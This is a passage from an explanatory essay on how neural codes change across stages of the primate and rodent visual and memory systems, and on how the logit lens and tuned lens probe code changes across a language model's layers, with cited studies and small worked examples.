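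The sum of the two neurons is 1 for an edge and 0 for a uniform surface, so the edge is now linearly readable. The same sum over the receptors is 2 for a bright uniform surface, which a decoder would misclassify as an edge. Both stages therefore carry the same information about the edge, but not along the same direction. The edge does not have the same effect at both stages either, because brightening the left receptor creates an edge if the right receptor is dark and removes one if the right receptor is bright.

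The example also shows that untangling one property can preserve or destroy information about others. The difference between the two neurons' outputs still shows which side of the edge is bright. Overall brightness is lost, since both uniform surfaces now produce (0, 0), but a third neuron computing a + b would have kept it.

DiCarlo and colleagues report that the signals reaching V1 are nearly as tangled as the pixels of the image. V1 then spreads them over about thirty times as many output neurons, which untangles them somewhat. At the end of the stream, a linear decoder that reads a few hundred IT neurons is almost perfectly accurate on the object categories tested, and it keeps working when the objects move or change size moderately. Decoders that read neurons from earlier areas do worse.

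Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, give an idea of how hard the early format is to use. They made 1,960 pictures of objects from seven categories, varying position, size, pose and background. Simple computer models of V1 and V2 stayed near chance at telling the categories apart, even when the decoder could draw highly curved boundaries. Such models do well when the objects vary less, so the variation causes the failure. Although these results come from models rather than neural recordings, they show that the claim that early and late stages carry the same information can be true in principle but of little use in practice.

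Untangling also continues within a single area. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution…*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found that for many difficult images, the object became linearly readable in IT only 150–200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The top layers of convolutional networks, which have no feedback, predicted about half of the image-driven variation in IT's earliest response but less than 20% in this later response. Kar and colleagues conclude that recurrent connections, through which a neuron's output can return to influence it, help make these objects readable. A brain area is only loosely comparable to a network layer, because its code can change within a tenth of a second.

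### What changes between V4 and IT

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ('Invariance') Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared the last two areas, V4 and IT. Populations of neurons in the two areas encoded natural images with similar fidelity, but IT's code depended more on combinations of features. Scrambling the images in a controlled way that disrupted these combinations affected IT much more than V4. IT was also more tolerant of changes that leave an object's identity intact, such as shifts in position.

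A summary statistic can stay the same even when the form of the code changes. Sparseness measures how few images a neuron responds to. It rises if the neuron becomes more selective and falls if it becomes more tolerant, because a tolerant neuron responds to many views of the objects it prefers. In *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, DiCarlo and Rust found that both properties increase between V4 and IT, and that their effects on sparseness cancel out. Equal scores therefore don't guarantee a stable code, which is a reason for caution about methods such as GCAV that aim for equal scores across layers.

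A brain area can tolerate changes in an object's position and still carry information about that position. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) showed macaques 64 three-dimensional objects at different positions, sizes and poses, in front of unrelated photographs. All three properties became more linearly readable along the ventral stream, as did others such as the object's perimeter and aspect ratio, and in IT they reached the level of human performance. A network trained to categorise objects reproduced the pattern across its layers.

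This is probably because the background also activates V1, so although V1 contains a detailed map of the visual field, finding the object's position requires knowing which active neurons are responding to the object. DiCarlo and colleagues explain how IT can hold identity and position together. A typical IT neuron has the same order of preference among objects wherever they appear, but responds more strongly at some positions than at others. It might fire 10 times for a face and 4 times for a car at the centre of view, but 5 and 2 times at the side. With many such neurons that have different preferences, one weighted sum of their responses would give the object's identity and another would give its position.

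Information about other properties does decrease. Meyers and colleagues (2015) recorded from the face patches, small regions of macaque cortex that respond strongly to faces. Patches nearer the front of the brain carried more information about whose face it was and less about which way the head was turned. Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded from 26 anaesthetised rats in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*. Across the visual areas recorded, information about how much light falls on a neuron's part of the visual field dropped sharply, while the neurons became better at distinguishing objects despite changes in position and size. In monkeys, however, *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (2013) reports that IT still encodes overall luminance.

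Whether later stages of the visual system discard a detail seems to depend on the detail, the animal and the brain region. In an artificial network, too, one would have to check each property separately rather than assume that later layers keep or lose all the information in earlier ones.

Decoding can also mislead as evidence that two areas carry the same information. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* reports recordings from human visual cortex, using pictures that separated an object's shape from its category. Linear decoders could classify the category even in data sets where the neurons' responses depended entirely on shape. A decoder might therefore identify "animal" from two areas even if one represents animals and the other represents shapes that animals have. Nicolson and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the "striped" probes in ResNet-50.

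### Measuring how untangled a representation is

Manifold capacity puts a number on untangling. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe it as the number of object classes that a linear decoder can read from a representation, relative to its size. To define it, take P objects and assign each at random to one of two groups. The task is to find a flat boundary in the space of N neurons that puts every view of every object on the correct side. In large populations, this is almost always possible as long as P/N is below a critical value and almost never possible above it. The capacity is that critical value:

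α = P/N

Capacity depends on the manifolds' radius, their dimension and the correlation between them. The radius is how far the views of one object spread around their average, and the dimension is the number of independent directions in which they spread. Smaller values of either make the objects easier to separate. If the manifolds of different objects are correlated, meaning they lie in similar directions, the objects are harder to separate and capacity falls.

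Two extreme cases show how much this matters. If every view of an object produces the same response, each manifold is a single point. For randomly placed points the capacity is 2, so 1,000 neurons can separate about 2,000 objects. If the views instead spread without limit in D directions, the boundary has to run parallel to all of those directions for every object, and the capacity is

α = 1/(D + ½)

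The same 1,000 neurons can separate about 667 objects when D = 1, but only about 49 when D = 20. Real object manifolds have a limited radius and fall between these cases.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied the theory to trained image classifiers in 2020. Capacity increased towards the output, while radius, dimension and correlation decreased. Chung and Abbott note that a single layer of identical units tends to improve some of these properties and worsen others, while common sequences of layers improve several together. A layer that seems to worsen the representation when examined on its own might therefore be preparing it for the next step.

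A linear layer can't make objects linearly separable if they weren't already, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum of the original responses. So if a linear decoder can separate objects at one layer but none could at the layer before, the network has done something nonlinear in between. That change is more than the quarter turn described earlier, which moves a concept to a new direction and computes nothing. A tool that treated all change between layers as rotation would miss the nonlinear step.

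Like sparseness, however, capacity can be equal at two layers that use different codes. A representation with small, high-dimensional manifolds can have the same capacity as one with large, low-dimensional manifolds.

### Texture and contrast from V1 to V4

In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) studied a property that becomes readable partway along the visual stream. They showed two macaques synthetic textures of two kinds: naturalistic textures, which contained edges, lines and contours like those in photographs, and noise textures, which matched them in orientation and spatial frequency but lacked these structures. Each texture appeared at seven levels of contrast while electrodes recorded from 58 sites in V1, 120 in V2 and 108 in V4.

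Lee and colleagues measured how well a site distinguishes the two kinds of texture using d′, the difference between its average responses to them divided by the average of the two standard deviations. At full contrast, the mean d′ was −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. On average, V4 sites responded half a standard deviation more strongly to the naturalistic textures, while V1 sites responded almost equally to both kinds.

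Contrast also affected responses in all three areas, often more than texture did. A high-contrast noise texture could therefore produce a stronger response than a low-contrast naturalistic one. The researchers trained a linear classifier on groups of 32 sites to recognise naturalistic textures, then tested it on pairs in which the noise texture had the higher contrast. The mean d′ was −0.79 in V2 and −0.25 in V4, so the classifiers for both areas tended to choose the wrong texture. V1 had the highest mean, 1.2, but only because its classifier had mostly learned to label low-contrast images as naturalistic, which is correct for every one of these pairs.

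Lee and colleagues then trained a second classifier to recognise contrast and removed its direction from the texture classifier. If w is the vector of weights for texture and u the vector of weights for contrast, the corrected weights are

w′ = w − [(w · u)/(u · u)] u

Suppose one site responds with c + t and another with c − t, where c is contrast and t is 1 for naturalistic textures and 0 for noise. A texture classifier with weights (2, 0) wrongly scores noise with c = 3 higher than a naturalistic texture with c = 1, giving them 6 and 4. The contrast classifier has weights (1, 1). Removing the component along (1, 1) from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which gives 0 for the noise and 2 for the naturalistic texture at any contrast.

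With this correction, the mean d′ for the same kind of pairs was 0.12 in V1, 0.45 in V2 and 1.6 in V4. V1's apparent success had almost disappeared, and V4 could now distinguish the textures well. The method works only if sites differ in how they respond to texture. If both sites in the example had responded with c + t, no weighting could have separated the two properties. In the recordings, too, variation in texture selectivity was the best predictor of success in all three areas.

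The same information about contrast is available in V1, V2 and V4, since linear classifiers read it well in each area. This is not true of texture if only linear decoders count, but V1 must carry texture information in some less accessible form, because V2 receives its visual input mainly from V1. The experiment did not test whether the direction stays the same across areas, since Lee and colleagues trained new classifiers for each one. The exact figures depend on the images. The difference between V2 and V4 was smaller in the team's earlier recordings, which used 35 texture families instead of five, at a finer scale. All the V1 sites came from one of the two animals.

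### Orientation from V1 to IT

Line orientation is among the first things V1 extracts from an image. The principle of efficient coding implies that later areas should not need to represent it again. Karami, Nigam and colleagues tested this in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026), using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, 1.2 millimetres across in this study. Two macaques, R and P, kept their eyes on a central point while striped gratings tilted at 45 or 135 degrees filled the screen. For each visual area, the researchers trained a linear decoder to tell the two orientations apart on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

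| Area | Monkey R | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| V3 | 57.5% (not significant) | 63.2% |
| V4 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TEO (back of IT) | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| TE (front of IT) | 59.9% | 59.4% |

Orientation was decodable in every ventral stream area of both animals except V3 in monkey R, which narrowly missed significance. Three areas outside the ventral stream showed no significant effect in either monkey, so the signal does not appear everywhere in the brain. The areas from V1 to IT therefore carry the same information about orientation, at least for these two angles.

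The way the areas hold this information does change. In V1 and V2, a small set of strongly tuned voxels carried most of it, while in later areas it was spread over many weakly tuned ones. Within IT, voxels that responded to faces, bodies and objects alike distinguished the orientations better than voxels that responded to only one of these categories. The voxels that responded to all three were also more strongly connected to V1, V2, V3 and V4. Karami and colleagues suggest that they act as hubs that receive information from earlier areas and distribute it within IT.

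A similar pattern appeared in 17 image classifiers that resemble the primate visual system in their responses and behaviour. In the second-to-last layer, units that responded to all three categories distinguished the gratings slightly better than units that responded to one. In most of the networks, earlier layers also influenced the three-category units more, but in four, including ResNet-50, they tended to influence them less. Karami and colleagues attribute this exception to residual connections, which they think drive low-level features out of later layers. This explanation is doubtful because a residual layer keeps whatever it does not actively erase, and one of the four networks, Inception-v4, has no residual connections in its standard form.

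Karami and colleagues tested whether the areas share a code by checking whether a decoder trained in one area would work in another, for all 15 pairs of the six areas. In the earlier area of each pair, they selected the voxels that best distinguished the two orientations. They matched each of these to the voxel in the later area whose activity correlated with it most strongly while the screen was blank. They then trained a linear decoder on the selected voxels and applied it unchanged to the matched ones. This tests for the "same direction", using the matching as a substitute for shared coordinates.

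The decoder worked in both monkeys only for the pair V1 and V2, with an accuracy of 68.3% in monkey R and 62.5% in monkey P. For the other 14 pairs, it either failed or worked in only one monkey. It no longer succeeded for V1 and V2 when the researchers instead matched voxels with weak or negative correlations. The V1 and V2 result also agrees with electrode recordings that found a "communication subspace", a limited set of activity patterns that the two areas share. Taken at face value, these results mean that the brain preserves information about orientation all the way to IT but keeps it in the same direction only from V1 to V2.

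The failures are weaker evidence than the success. Karami and colleagues point out that the failures could reflect a complex, nonlinear transformation between the areas or the limited precision of functional MRI, which averages over thousands of neurons in each voxel. Decoders trained and tested within the later areas were often right less than 60% of the time, which left little room for a transferred decoder to succeed. The matching was also strict, pairing voxels one to one. If V4 held the same orientation signal as V2 but each of its voxels mixed the signals of several V2 voxels, the decoder could fail even though the change was linear. Fitting a linear map from one area's voxels to the other's before applying the decoder would help distinguish these possibilities.

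## Why would a brain re-code something it already represents?

Studying a single population of neurons that changes its own code can help explain why brains re-code information, because the population could have kept the old code. Comparing V2 with V4 does not explain this, because the two areas consist of different neurons and could hardly share a code exactly. Experiments on single populations suggest that re-coding can protect a memory from new input and control which signals reach other areas. But some codes change for weeks without any known benefit, and others stay stable.

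### Protecting a memory from new input

In *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations* (2021), Libby and Buschman played mice sequences of four chords. Each sequence began with either the pair A, B or the pair X, Y. The third chord was usually C after A and B, and a different chord, C′, after X and Y. A fifth of the sequences had the wrong third chord. Seven mice heard 1,500 sequences a day for four days while the researchers recorded from a total of 522 neurons in their auditory cortex.

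For each day, Libby and Buschman trained a linear classifier to distinguish A from X while the chord was playing, and another to distinguish C from C′. On the first day the classifiers' directions were 94 degrees apart, so the pairs of chords had nearly independent codes. By the fourth day the angle had shrunk to 77 degrees, so hearing A now also pushed the activity towards C, which amounts to predicting the chord that usually follows.

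The alignment had a drawback, because C′ also pushed the activity towards X. When C′ unexpectedly followed A on the fourth day, the first classifier's output pointed to X, a chord that the mouse had not heard in that sequence. But the neurons still encoded the first chord, since a new classifier trained on activity during the third chord could distinguish sequences that began with A from those that began with X. Its direction was nearly perpendicular (94 degrees) to the one that separates C from C′, so the third chord hardly affected its output.

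Two kinds of neurons produced this change. "Stable" neurons kept their preference for A or X throughout the sequence, while "switching" neurons reversed theirs. The stable neurons' average weight was 0.18 in the classifier for the chord being played and 0.17 in the classifier for the remembered chord. The switching neurons' average weight went from 0.14 to −0.12.

Two neurons, one stable and one switching, are enough to show the effect. We can write their activity as a pair of numbers, stable neuron first, where each number is the neuron's deviation from its average firing rate. Their activity is (1, 1) while A plays and (−1, −1) while X plays. By the third chord the switching neuron has reversed, so the memory of A is (1, −1) and the memory of X is (−1, 1). Since the mouse has learned to associate C with A, suppose C adds (1, 1) and C′ adds (−1, −1).

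| First and third chord | Memory of the first | After the third | Sum | Stable minus switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| A, C′ | (1, −1) | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| X, C | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| X, C′ | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The sum identifies the third chord and the difference identifies the first. Without the switch, A followed by C′ would give (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). X followed by C would also give (0, 0), so the two sequences would be indistinguishable.

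A fixed probe that read only the stable neuron could at first tell A from X, since that neuron is at 1 after A and −1 after X, both before and after the switch. A stable code was therefore available, but it would fail whenever the third chord was unexpected, because the neuron is at 0 both when C′ follows A and when C follows X.

The step from (1, 1) to (1, −1) is a quarter turn, like the one in the toy network for stripes. That turn computed nothing because it rotated everything in the layer together. Here only the remembered information turns, while new input still arrives along the original direction. A tool that turned the memory back would give A a single consistent direction, but it would mix up a chord that is playing with one that has ended.

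In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Buschman compares the rotation to turning a full sheet of notepaper sideways and writing in the margins. The article also reports that in the pair's computer models, this mix of neurons made the two codes independent with fewer cells and less energy than other methods. It is less clear whether rotation is efficient in general. A reviewer of *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics* objected that purely feedforward models seemed to preserve the signal about as well. The mice had no task, so the experiment does not show that they used the memory.

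### Whether protection requires a new code

A network can also protect a memory without changing its code. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (2025), Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues studied recurrent networks that had to remember one direction while a second, distracting direction appeared. Networks trained without distractors remembered the direction to within 10 degrees on average but failed once distractors appeared, which shows that protecting a memory is a separate ability from storing it.

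The researchers then built four networks by hand, each with a different form of protection:

- *Gating*: activity in the memory units shuts off the input.
- *Strong attractor*: the connections among the memory units are so strong that later input hardly shifts their activity.
- *Reshuffled tuning*: each unit changes its preferred direction by a random amount, which spreads the effect of later input thinly.
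- *Inverted tuning*: slightly fewer than half of the units reverse their preference, so the effects of later input largely cancel out.

The units' preferences stay the same in the first two networks and change in the last two. All four performed about as well as networks trained with distractors, so re-coding is one solution among several.

The trained networks relied heavily on re-coding. Averaged over 20 networks, changes in tuning reduced how strongly input acted on the memory to about 6% of its original value. The input connections were also only 0.46 times as strong as the connections among the memory units. The product of these two ratios is roughly 0.03, and in the hand-built networks a product below 0.25 was enough for good performance. By that standard, the changes in tuning would have protected the memory without the weaker input connections, which would not have been enough on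 their own.

Zahorodnii and colleagues compared these networks with neurons in the medial superior temporal area of macaques, which responds to visual motion. In two sets of recordings, some neurons kept their preferred direction after the stimulus disappeared and others reversed it, as in the mice. A network that combined gating with inverted tuning matched the recordings best.

Monkeys in a separate experiment made more errors when the distractor was close to the remembered location than when it was far away. Inverted tuning alone predicts the opposite, but inverted tuning combined with gating predicts this pattern. This suggests that the monkeys' brains use both a fixed gate and a changing code. The trained networks mostly reshuffled their tuning instead of inverting it, so brains and artificial networks may re-code differently even when they do it to solve the same problem.

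### Stable codes for working memory

Much of the evidence for stable memory codes comes from the prefrontal cortex, which helps hold information in mind. Murray and colleagues reported in 2017 that it has a stable population code for working memory, even though the activity of individual neurons changes over time in different ways. For example, while a monkey remembers a location on the left, two neurons might have the activity (3, 1) early in the delay, (2, 2) in the middle and (1, 3) at the end. For a location on the right, they might go from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Their sum stays at 4 for left and 1 for right, so a probe that adds them can read the memory along the same direction throughout the delay.

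Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, found a different kind of stability in recordings from four monkeys that had to remember a location and then look at it. The code changed while the monkeys saw the target, stored its location and responded. But the patterns for different locations kept the same relation to one another throughout these changes and the delay, so the geometry of the code stayed stable.

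A fixed probe can still fail when the geometry is stable, as it did after the quarter turn in the toy network for stripes. But if all the distances between patterns stay the same, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) is enough to match the old patterns to the new ones.

Stable and changing codes can also coexist. *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* reports a mixture of both in two prefrontal regions, and discusses theories in which the balance depends on the task rather than the network's architecture. But the task may not determine the code either. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, networks trained on the same task developed four kinds of solution, some with persistent activity and others with changing activity.

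A brain may sometimes change a code so that a later stage can keep a fixed readout. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, modelled an experiment in which macaques held several items in memory until a cue told them which one mattered. Before the cue, the prefrontal cortex stored the items in separate sets of activity patterns. After the cue, whichever item was chosen rotated into a common set of patterns, so a single readout could serve every item.

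### Controlling what reaches another area

A brain area may also re-code a signal to control where it goes. The Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) describes an experiment by Semedo and colleagues on the visual areas V1 and V2. V1's response to a picture varies a little each time an animal sees it, and the researchers asked which of these fluctuations also appear in V2. They found that only fluctuations within a small set of patterns did, and they called this set a communication subspace.

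To find it, they used reduced rank regression, which *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes as the most popular method for the purpose. It predicts the activity y of V2 from the activity x of V1 as

y ≈ Bx

where B is a matrix of weights that can pass on only a limited number of independent patterns. If a few patterns predict V2 as well as an unrestricted B does, the communication subspace has few dimensions. Semedo and colleagues found no such bottleneck between two groups of neurons within V1. The strongest patterns in V1 were also not necessarily the ones related to V2.

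The two neurons from the chord example show how this would route signals. Suppose one area receives their sum and another receives their difference. The pattern (1, 1) changes the input to the first area by 2 and to the second by 0, while (1, −1) does the reverse. Both neurons take part in both patterns and send signals to both areas. Moving a signal from (1, 1) to (1, −1) redirects it from the first area to the second without changing any connections. Adam Kohn, one of the researchers, suggests that a brain could presumably do this faster than it could change its synapses.

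In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* (2022), Semedo, Jasper and colleagues went on to compare signals travelling in opposite directions. They recorded from V1 and V2 in three anaesthetised monkeys, and from V1 and V4 in two awake monkeys. Just after a striped grating appeared, activity in V1 best matched activity in V2 about 3 milliseconds later, which suggests signals were mainly travelling forward. After the grating disappeared, V2 tended to lead V1.

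The patterns that linked the two areas changed as well. During the blank screen, patterns fitted just after the grating appeared captured only 36% as much of the correlation between the areas as patterns fitted to the blank screen. The passage of time alone doesn't explain this difference, because midway through the grating's presentation, patterns fitted late in the presentation captured 94% as much as patterns fitted to the middle. The same neurons took part in both the grating and blank-screen periods. Semedo and colleagues conclude that separate patterns let V1 receive feedback without directly disturbing what it sends forward.

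These recordings show correlations, and the direction in which signals travel is inferred from their timing. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) tested causation by briefly silencing either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but the set of neurons it affected changed within about a tenth of a second. The influence of feedback on V1 shifted even faster when the picture predicted a reward. Communication channels therefore exist and depend on context, but the idea that brains re-code particular content in order to route it remains a hypothesis.

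### Drift across days

Codes can also change over much longer periods. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run through a virtual maze. Although the mice performed steadily, 60% of the neurons that responded strongly at a particular place in the maze changed their preferred place within two weeks, and 80% did so within 30 days. Unlike memory rotation, this drift happens while the animal repeats the same task.

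A linear decoder fitted to one day's recordings could estimate the mouse's position, speed and heading on that day, but it became less accurate the further the test day was from that day. Rule and colleagues then fitted a single decoder to several days at once. It did better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random, but significantly worse than a separate decoder fitted to each day. A fixed linear readout can therefore keep working for a while, though less accurately.

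The readout still works because some changes in activity don't affect it. The two prefrontal neurons above could move from (3, 1) to (1, 3) without changing their sum, but a move to (3, 3) would change it. The parietal drift was more aligned with the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial than with those that encode behaviour. But it affected the behaviour-encoding directions far more than chance would predict, so the readout must eventually change too. Letting the decoder's weights change by about 12–25% per session was enough to match the daily decoders. Rule and colleagues consider this much change biologically feasible.

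Such a readout needs information about how to adjust. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (2026), Micou and O'Leary simulated one that learns the neurons' preferences on the first day and afterwards uses only their activity. Neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together, so if a neuron stops firing with one group and starts firing with another, the readout infers that its preference has changed. This kept the readout accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance, though errors eventually accumulated.

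The method works better when a few neurons make large jumps than when all of them shift slightly, because small shifts look like noise. In real recordings, Micou and O'Leary attributed 73.6% of the changes in parietal cortex to sudden jumps, compared with 57.8% in V1, which drifts more slowly. The difference between the areas could be due to chance, and the simulated readout is an idealised best case, so it is unknown whether brains adapt this way.

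Some aspects of a code stay stable during drift. Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, played 34 sounds to mice over 15 days. Individual neurons changed their preferences and old decoders gradually failed, but the pattern of similarities between the responses to different sounds barely changed. The researchers then destroyed 30–40 sound-responsive neurons in each of ten mice. This disrupted the pattern, but it recovered within three days, mainly because previously unresponsive neurons began responding to sound. The auditory cortex appears to actively maintain the relations between sounds while the neurons that encode them change.

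None of these experiments shows that drift is useful. Micou and O'Leary discuss the idea that drift is a by-product of learning rules that keep operating after an animal has mastered a task. If so, a population's code can change for weeks without any benefit.

### How far the comparison with transformers holds

A brain area can hardly avoid re-coding what it receives. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) models each V2 neuron as receiving a weighted sum of V1 responses, together with signals from its neighbours, while V2 sends signals back to V1. The model has no equivalent of a transformer's residual stream, which preserves a code unless a layer writes something that changes it.

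A transformer may change how it encodes a concept for no particular reason, even if it could have kept the same code. Training optimizes the network's output rather than the consistency of its internal codes, so a harmless change could persist.

Memory rotation is a closer parallel because it happens within one population, with moments in time corresponding to layers. But a transformer would handle the mouse's problem differently. If each chord were a token with its own stream, C′ could not overwrite A, and later tokens could still retrieve A through attention, which copies information between streams. What layers write to a single stream can still interfere, because the stream has limited room. Moving old information out of the way could help, but a layer could also write the new information to unused coordinates.

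The idea of communication subspaces applies in part to transformers. A transformer layer reads the residual stream through weight matrices, so, like a brain area, it can respond to some directions and ignore others. But within one forward pass, later layers send nothing back to earlier ones, so there is no feedback to keep separate from feedforward signals.

A model with fixed weights doesn't drift across days. Its code may differ between layer 10 and layer 20, but the same weights produce that difference every time. A correction fitted once for each layer, as in the tuned lens, therefore doesn't go out of date the way a decoder for a mouse's parietal cortex does.

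The chord experiment suggests a way to test whether a particular change in a transformer is useful. Libby and Buschman saw that an unexpected chord replaced A with X along the direction that the memory had left. In a transformer, a researcher could move a concept back to its earlier direction and check whether later layers overwrite it. They would also have to adjust the layers that read the concept in its new direction, or the output would get worse just because those layers could no longer read it. If the network still worked as well after that adjustment, the new code was probably unnecessary.

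## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens show about change across a language model's layers?

Before asking whether a change of code is useful, we need to know whether the code changes, which is not obvious for a transformer. The logit lens and the tuned lens are the standard tools for checking this. Both turn the residual stream at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

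A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final vector by a matrix called the unembedding, W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Just before this, a step called LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. The final vector is the state h at some middle layer plus everything that the n later layers add, so the scores are

LayerNorm(h + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) W

where F₁ to Fₙ are the later updates. The logit lens sets all of these updates to zero:

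LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W

This assumes that every word keeps the same direction across layers, so the direction that raises the score of "Paris" at the end of the network must also represent "Paris" in the middle.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The main examples come from a version with 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, then better guesses, and by the middle of the network the eventual answer was usually among the top candidates. After the words "model with 175" in a text about GPT-3, earlier layers favoured "million", but the final output was a comma.

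For example, suppose the stream holds only two numbers, the score of "million" and the score of the comma, and there is no LayerNorm. If the state in the middle is (0.6, 0.2), the logit lens gives "million". If the remaining layers add (−0.1, 0.9), the final vector is (0.5, 1.1) and the model outputs the comma. As long as the code stays the same across layers, the lens shows the running total of what has been added to the stream.

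nostalgebraist had expected early layers to look like the input token and late layers to look like the output, with a gradual switch in between. Instead, the state after the very first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input. An addendum softens this finding. The comparison relied on KL divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another and is not a true distance. When readers suggested comparing each layer with the input directly, the initial jump turned out to be much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. It had stopped being the top readout, but traces of it remained.

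A logit lens readout at one position can miss a word that is still readable at another. One prompt described what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then began a second sentence that called for the same word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but at the position where it made the prediction, the word ranked low until the very last layers. At its first occurrence, "plasma" stayed highly readable from layer to layer. Attention could have copied it from there in the last layers, or earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick up. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

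nostalgebraist gives two reasons why the layers should share a code. First, a residual layer leaves the stream unchanged unless training teaches it to do something else. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the penalty, while a single change of size 1 adds 1.

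Neither reason makes a shared code necessary. A network could rotate its whole vector at the start of every layer and still perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2. The logit lens would then produce gibberish at the middle layers, even though the network had lost no information. A sensible readout is therefore good evidence that a layer already holds a prediction in the final code, but gibberish is only weak evidence that the layer holds no prediction.

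### Where the logit lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens failed on the GPT-Neo family, and that keeping the last layer in place while setting only the updates before it to zero helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the readouts still make no sense before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top readout was often the input token in more than half of the layers, whereas in GPT-2 the readouts changed quickly from input to output. How long the input stays readable therefore depends on the model.

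The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large amount of text, once for the model's final output (p) and once for the lens (q). They then computed the KL divergence between the two averages:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂[p(v)/q(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v. If the lens favoured no token unduly, the result would be zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Since 4 bits correspond to a factor of 2⁴ = 16 and 5 bits to a factor of 32, the lens typically gave a token one sixteenth to one thirty-second of the average probability that the model gave it. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ enormously in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

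Such a bias makes it risky to describe the sequence of readouts as a model revising its prediction. A forecaster whose estimates always move in the same direction should have started further along. Anyone who knew the bias could predict how the readouts would move without looking at the text, so some of the movement comes from the lens.

### The tuned lens

Part of the problem is that the later updates do not average to zero. If the remaining layers add (0, 3) to almost every vector, setting their updates to zero underrates the second word by about 3 every time. Adding a constant b = (0, 3) to the state would fix this. But a constant can't help if the middle layer stores its prediction along different directions from the last layer, so Belrose and colleagues also multiply the state by a matrix A:

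TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own translator, made up of A and b. If a network's later layers only rotated every vector by a quarter turn, an A that performed the same rotation would make the readout intelligible again.

Training adjusts only the translators, not the model. Each translator initially changes nothing (A is the identity matrix and b is zero). Training then minimises the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. The target is the model's final prediction, even if it is wrong. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model had not learned. Training a full set of translators took them less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

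On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had much less bias. It also gave sensible readouts for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In Pythia 12B, the top readout tended to stop changing at a later layer for harder examples, meaning those the model learned later in training. This correlation was positive in all 11 reported tasks and stronger than the logit lens's correlation in eight of them. On a task about duplicate questions, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

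The choice of lens matters little for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check and saw no sign that this significantly affected its results.

### How far the code drifts

Belrose and colleagues also measured drift across layers in Pythia 12B without using a lens. At each layer they computed a covariance matrix C, which records how strongly each coordinate of the stream varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared two layers by

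⟨C₁, C₂⟩ / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖)

where ⟨C₁, C₂⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖C‖ is the square root of ⟨C, C⟩. The result is 1 if the matrices are the same apart from overall scale.

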